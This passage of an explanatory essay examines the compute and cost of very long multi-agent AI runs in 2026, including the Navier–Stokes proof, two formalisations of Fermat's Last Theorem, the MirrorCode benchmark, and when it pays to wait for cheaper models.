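Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with some exceptions, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more compute relative to human cost. For long tasks that are easy to check, he suggests that doubling the length of task a model can complete might take eight times the compute. The model's cost as a fraction of human cost would then rise fourfold with each doubling, from 5% to 20% to 80%, and the third doubling would make the model more expensive than a person.

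Greenblatt's charts use invented data to illustrate his argument, so they can't show which kind of progress was more common. AISI's cyber results give real figures for one part of the argument. Raising the token budget 20-fold let the best models complete tasks about seven times as long, so tokens per hour of human work rose almost threefold. But this compares different budgets for the same models, while his claim is about what happens when a new model replaces an old one.

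A reader of Greenblatt's essay suggested checking whether the cost of inference doubles faster than the length of tasks that models can complete. If it does, newer models cost more for each hour of human work they replace. The comparison has to use costs for tasks near the limit of each model's ability, because an average over a whole test also depends on how many easy tasks the test includes. It would also have to count failed runs, which can account for much of the cost on the hardest tasks.

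## Reports of single tasks solved in very long runs

Price records describe ordinary use, but the largest thinking budgets go to a few exceptional tasks. In 2026, AI companies reported several results that teams of agents had reached after days or weeks of work. Like medical case reports, which each describe a single patient, these accounts can show that something is possible, and sometimes how it came about, but not how often it happens.

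### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that a team of agents had proved that such a breakdown can happen. In the proof, a smooth force drives a fluid from rest to breakdown while the fluid's energy stays finite.

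OpenAI launched the first agents on 1 September. It gave separate groups different versions of each open Millennium problem. For example, some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth while others tried to disprove it. It also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these, about fluids without viscosity (the Euler equations), in about 50 hours.

Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group for follow-up prompts, and switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

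| | Navier–Stokes | All problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 130 billion | 300 billion |
| Messages sent by agents | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Price at $50 per million tokens | $6.5 million | $15 million |
| FLOP with 100 billion active parameters | 2.6 × 10²² | 6 × 10²² |
| FLOP with 1 trillion active parameters | 2.6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²³ |

The $15 million figure comes from Willison's (2026) blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, named after OpenAI's announcement. Willison used the public price of GPT-6 Astra, although the agents ran on a stronger, unreleased model whose costs are unknown. The figure also excludes the cost of the text the agents read and of staff time.

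Writing 130 billion tokens in 88 hours takes an average of about 410,000 tokens per second, or 41 for each of 10,000 agents. But the 10,000 figure covers only the group that found the proof, while the token count appears to cover all the work on Navier–Stokes. The group may also have been smaller before staff moved agents into it. If most of the work happened in the 38 hours after the Euler result, 10,000 agents would have written about 95 tokens per second each. Both speeds are realistic for current hardware. A single agent writing 152 tokens per second, the top speed in Erdil's example, would have needed 27 years.

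The run used little compute compared with training. The round-number model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 460 times as much as it would use to write 130 billion tokens. The ratio is the same for a model with 1 trillion active parameters trained on the same 20 trillion tokens, because both amounts are proportional to the number of active parameters. The proof therefore used about 0.2% as much compute as a training run, or 2.4% if the agents read ten new tokens for every one they wrote. Under the simple cost model, a single task would get a far larger share, but OpenAI did not train the model for this problem alone.

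The 88 hours may not include all the thinking behind the proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year with the help of Claude and Codex. OpenAI began its work after hearing a rumour that it later connected with the pair. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the pair's method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins, although the magazine reports that the Navier–Stokes solution followed a similar method. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

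Even a rumour that someone else has solved a problem is evidence that the problem is within reach, so it can justify a much larger budget, just as repeated failures are a reason to stop. Willison suggests that knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to trigger millions of dollars of spending.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but it still had to be *formalised*, or written so that a computer can check every step. A community project led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began this work in 2024, and mathematicians expected it to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalised the proof in 11 days in August 2026.

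Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the agents formalised an account of Wiles's argument from 1995, rather than the modern proof his own project follows. The result has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and took about 6 billion output tokens. Beam AI gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, which is roughly comparable to the internal model the agents used. At that price, the output would cost about $300,000.

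Anthropic soon repeated the task with a newer model. The table combines its account of the first run with figures from Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |
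| Human direction | occasional advice on priorities | none during the run |
| Starting material | existing Lean libraries | existing Lean library, 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first run |

The newer model probably accounts for some of the saving, but the comparison can't show how much. The 60 statements divided the proof into stages, and the 47 lemmas spared the agents some of the work. Anthropic also knew by then that a team of agents could finish the proof.

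Some proofs of this kind need smaller budgets. Anthropic researchers formalised Vinogradov's Three Primes Theorem in three days using three personal Claude Max subscriptions. The theorem is that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### Finite groups and the Riemann hypothesis

The largest formal proof so far is of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and that the agents wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean.

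If each line took about 460 to 1,080 tokens, as in the two Fermat runs, the whole proof took 20 to 46 billion tokens. This is a rough guess, because agents may differ greatly in how much work they discard for each line they keep. The human contribution was also considerable. The project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), credits 31 people and shows the detailed plan they gave the agents at the start.

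Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the agents' proof had to depart from the published record, the most serious in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Resolving the problems also produced a new theorem, so long formalisation runs can include some original mathematics, although most of the ideas are already available.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found in collaboration with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers.

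The proof was released without a compute figure. At the Fermat runs' rates, writing 17 million lines would take about 8 to 18 billion tokens, not counting the search for the idea. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude had earlier found a new lower bound related to the zeta function in two sessions, with 31 million output tokens, about one four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total. A problem's difficulty and fame are therefore poor guides to how much compute a new result will need.

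### Rebuilding a program

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, tests long programming jobs. An agent has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one, which it can run without seeing the source code or using the internet. Software compares the outputs of the two programs, including on tests that the agent never sees.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take a programmer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. At $100 an hour, that work would cost $8,000 to $68,000, so the agent's cost was 0.4% to 3% of the human cost, the measure Greenblatt recommends. Even the best rebuilt versions failed one of 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command for changing dates.

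Another MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI cites it as an example of the budgets the benchmark allows, so its length alone doesn't show that the run succeeded.

All the programs are public, so a model may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild others they seemed to have memorized. Memorization may have helped, but it doesn't explain all the results.

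In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes a larger project, in which 16 agents working at once wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The compiler could build the kernel of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

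### The runs that nobody reports

Companies choose which successes to publish. Suppose a company tries 100 famous problems and has a 2% chance of solving each. It has an 87% chance of solving at least one, and publishing only its successes would make the method look far more reliable than it is.

OpenAI disclosed more than most by reporting its total for all the problems. The 170 billion tokens not used on Navier–Stokes include those used for the Euler success and for Millennium problems that the agents did not solve. A buyer of proofs would also have to pay for the unsuccessful attempts, so $15 million is a better estimate of the cost per major success than $6.5 million. But staff moved agents off the other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so those attempts don't show what the agents could have done with the full budget.

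Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat also failed. The 6 billion tokens seem to cover only the later, successful run, although about 7% of the proof's lines (excluding boilerplate) came from the failed attempts. Before the second run, Martin's team tried putting about 100 agents on one shared machine. More than half of those runs used up the memory, disk space or processing power, and the team had to stop or restart them.

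MirrorCode is more informative about reliability because Epoch AI sets the tasks in advance and counts the failures. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with a solve rate of 56%. For the current leaderboard, each agent tries 30 tasks three times, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

### How teams of agents organise the work

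In Anthropic's early attempts at Fermat, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Compaction lets one agent continue past its context window, but it doesn't tell other agents what remains to be done. The team solved this with Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. The platform breaks a theorem into small statements that people or agents can prove in parallel, and records which statements depend on which (DAPLab, *Prove2Me*, 2026).

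The process works like this:

- An agent splits a large statement into smaller ones and adds them to a shared graph.
- Other agents usually check that each new statement is true as written.
- An agent asks the graph which statements are ready, picks one and tries to prove it.
- Lean checks the proof. Once all the smaller statements have proofs, the large one follows.

Each statement has its own file, so agents don't overwrite one another's work. It also has a plain-language description, so agents can find results to reuse.

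Checking statements first matters because an agent can waste days trying to prove a false one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, includes several examples. On the third day, one agent pointed out a false claim in another's plan, and the second agent dropped that approach. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take days, but on the fourth day another noticed that it depended on a theorem the project had estimated would take months.

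The agents' estimates could also be too pessimistic. On the fifth morning, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major part of the proof would take one to three weeks. They finished it that evening. An agent that used this estimate to decide whether to continue might have stopped a few hours before finishing.

For the second Fermat run, Martin's team replaced Prove2Me with general tools. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in a database. They submitted their proofs to a shared file store, where a grader checked them. The software reminded the lead agent 19 times how much time remained.

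Adding agents sped up the work much less than proportionally. If "dozens" means 50, the second run had 20 times as many agents and a third as much to write, so it would have been 60 times as fast if the agents had shared the work perfectly, but it was only nine times as fast. On the same assumption, each agent wrote about 126 tokens per second in the first run and 19 in the second, perhaps because agents had to wait for Lean or for one another.

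Proofs are unusually easy to divide among agents, since an agent can use a theorem without knowing how another agent proved it. In software, a change to one part often affects others. In experiments with groups of agents, Anthropic found that coordination becomes much harder when the agents depend on one another. To test this, it had groups of different sizes each spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game.

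### Trusting the checker

Long runs need checkers even more than short runs do, because if an agent can't tell a sound step from a flawed one, every later step may depend on a mistake. Lean can clearly establish whether each step of a proof is valid, which partly explains why so many of the successful runs are in mathematics.

A proof checker can itself have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a false proof only a few lines long. It affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. A team of agents that makes millions of attempts is more likely to come across such a bug than a person writing one proof, because the agents keep any attempt that Lean accepts.

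Using several checkers greatly reduces this risk, because a false proof would have to pass all of them. Anthropic ran two independent checkers on the first Fermat proof, and one of them also confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement in Lean's library. This comparison is necessary because Lean can verify a proof even if its author has stated the wrong theorem.

MirrorCode has an exact target in the original program's output, but few other fields have anything comparable. A company that wants a new business plan or a government that wants a new policy has no such target, so a team of agents could work for 88 hours and leave its user no better able to judge the result.

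### Compute extrapolation

Developers can't practically give a model thousands of practice tasks the size of the Navier–Stokes run, because ten thousand of them would take 22 times as much compute as the round-number model's original training. Very long runs are therefore useful only if a model can benefit from more compute than it had on its practice tasks.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls this ability *compute extrapolation*. A model that learned in training to reason for up to 100,000 tokens would keep improving with a million if it had this ability, but might gain nothing from them otherwise. The same distinction applies to the number of agents in a team and to the number of passes through a looped transformer.

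A single unusually long practice task would teach a model little, so Tillman ignores outliers. Let L be the compute per task below which 99% of the training compute falls. Compute extrapolation is any improvement from using more than L on a task, and Tillman describes it with two numbers. The *ceiling* is the multiple of L at which performance stops rising. The *slope*, p, compares the gains beyond L with those expected from the earlier curve f:

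performance with compute C = f(L) + p × (f(C) − f(L))

Suppose a model scores 50% at L = 100,000 tokens, and its score has been rising by ten points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The curve then predicts 70% at 10 million tokens. If the model actually scores 60%, its slope is 0.5, because it gained half the predicted 20 points. If its score stops rising at 2 million tokens, its ceiling is 20, because 2 million is 20 times L.

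Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 had almost no compute extrapolation, and that developers began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. The ceiling is probably higher where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics or hacking. This fits AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets on cyber tasks, and experiments by Liu and colleagues in which agents were still improving at 100 million tokens, but more slowly than before.

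These reports don't measure a ceiling or a slope, because outsiders don't know L. A newer model might gain more from long runs only because its developer trained it on longer tasks. It would still be more useful, but its gains might stop abruptly beyond the new limit.

OpenAI began training its new model on 28 August, only four days before it launched the agents for the Navier–Stokes run. The model can't have completed many 88-hour practice tasks in that time, although earlier training may have included some. It therefore probably had to extrapolate from its training, perhaps mostly to a larger team of agents. Each of 10,000 agents would have written an average of only 13 million tokens, which is much closer to what would be practical in training.

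But OpenAI's staff also helped by passing ideas between groups, and we can't tell from a single success how results change with the number of agents. Measuring that would require giving the same problems to teams of perhaps 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents and comparing the results.

### Results that people can reuse

Most inference compute produces an answer for one user. But a proof or program produced in a single run can serve many people, so the compute per use falls as use grows, as it does for training compute.

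Suppose a company could pay a model ten cents to process each data file, or pay $251 once for a program that does the same job almost for free. The program is cheaper after 2,510 files. Because long thinking at the start replaces thinking on every later task, a long run may be the cheapest choice across all users even if it seems too expensive for one.

Formal proofs are well suited to reuse because other proofs can build on them without anyone checking them again. The first Fermat run adapted 106 files from two earlier projects, and the second run used 47 lemmas from the first. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library built for reuse. The library covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry in about 16 million lines, and researchers and agents can import its theorems.

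Some results are harder to reuse. Anthropic acknowledges that the first Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Lean's main library would accept. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann hypothesis proof ran past 250,000 pages. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem, but until somebody explains the proof, they can't easily apply its ideas to other problems.

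The value V in the stopping rule should include what the solution is worth to everyone who later uses it. If the chance of success rises by ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, the rule T = 0.043 × V / c sets spending at about 4.3% of the solution's value. Spending $6.5 million then makes sense only for a result worth at least $150 million. If the chance of success rose faster with spending, a less valuable result would justify the same amount.

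At list price, OpenAI's run would have cost more than the $1 million prize, which the company doesn't intend to claim. But OpenAI had reasons to spend the money that a university seeking only the proof would not have had. It was also evaluating a new model, and Willison thinks it saw an opportunity to demonstrate the model's power.

### Waiting for a cheaper model

Someone with an expensive problem can also wait for prices to fall. Suppose the cost of a solution falls by a factor of g per year, and having the solution is worth v dollars per year. Waiting a little longer saves money at a rate of (current cost × ln g) per year and loses v. It is therefore best to start when:

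cost = v / ln g

At the 13-fold annual fall that Roodman and Emberson's estimate implies, this is about five months' worth of benefits. At a factor of 5, it is about seven and a half. For a run that costs $6.5 million today:

| Value of having the solution | Best wait if costs fall 13-fold a year | Best wait if costs fall 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a year | 13 months | 18 months |
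| $10 million a year | 2 months | 10 days |
| $100 million a year | none | none |

Waiting rarely makes sense for cheap runs. Someone who would pay $1,000 a year for a program like gotree should have it built immediately for $251, because five months of use is worth more to them than that.

The formula assumes that today's model would succeed with enough compute. If it wouldn't, waiting for a better one may be the only option. According to Import AI (2026), leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% on MirrorCode and could rebuild only simpler programs. A larger budget might not have helped them much.

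Competition can make waiting less attractive to each developer. The first team to prove a theorem gets most of the credit, even if a rival could prove it a few months later for a fraction of the cost. A few months' delay may matter little to everyone else, and two teams racing to the same result may duplicate much of the work.

Waiting can also reduce the compute a task needs, because a later run can build on someone else's first attempt. The second Fermat run used a third as many tokens as the first, but its agents began with lemmas that the first run's agents had proved.
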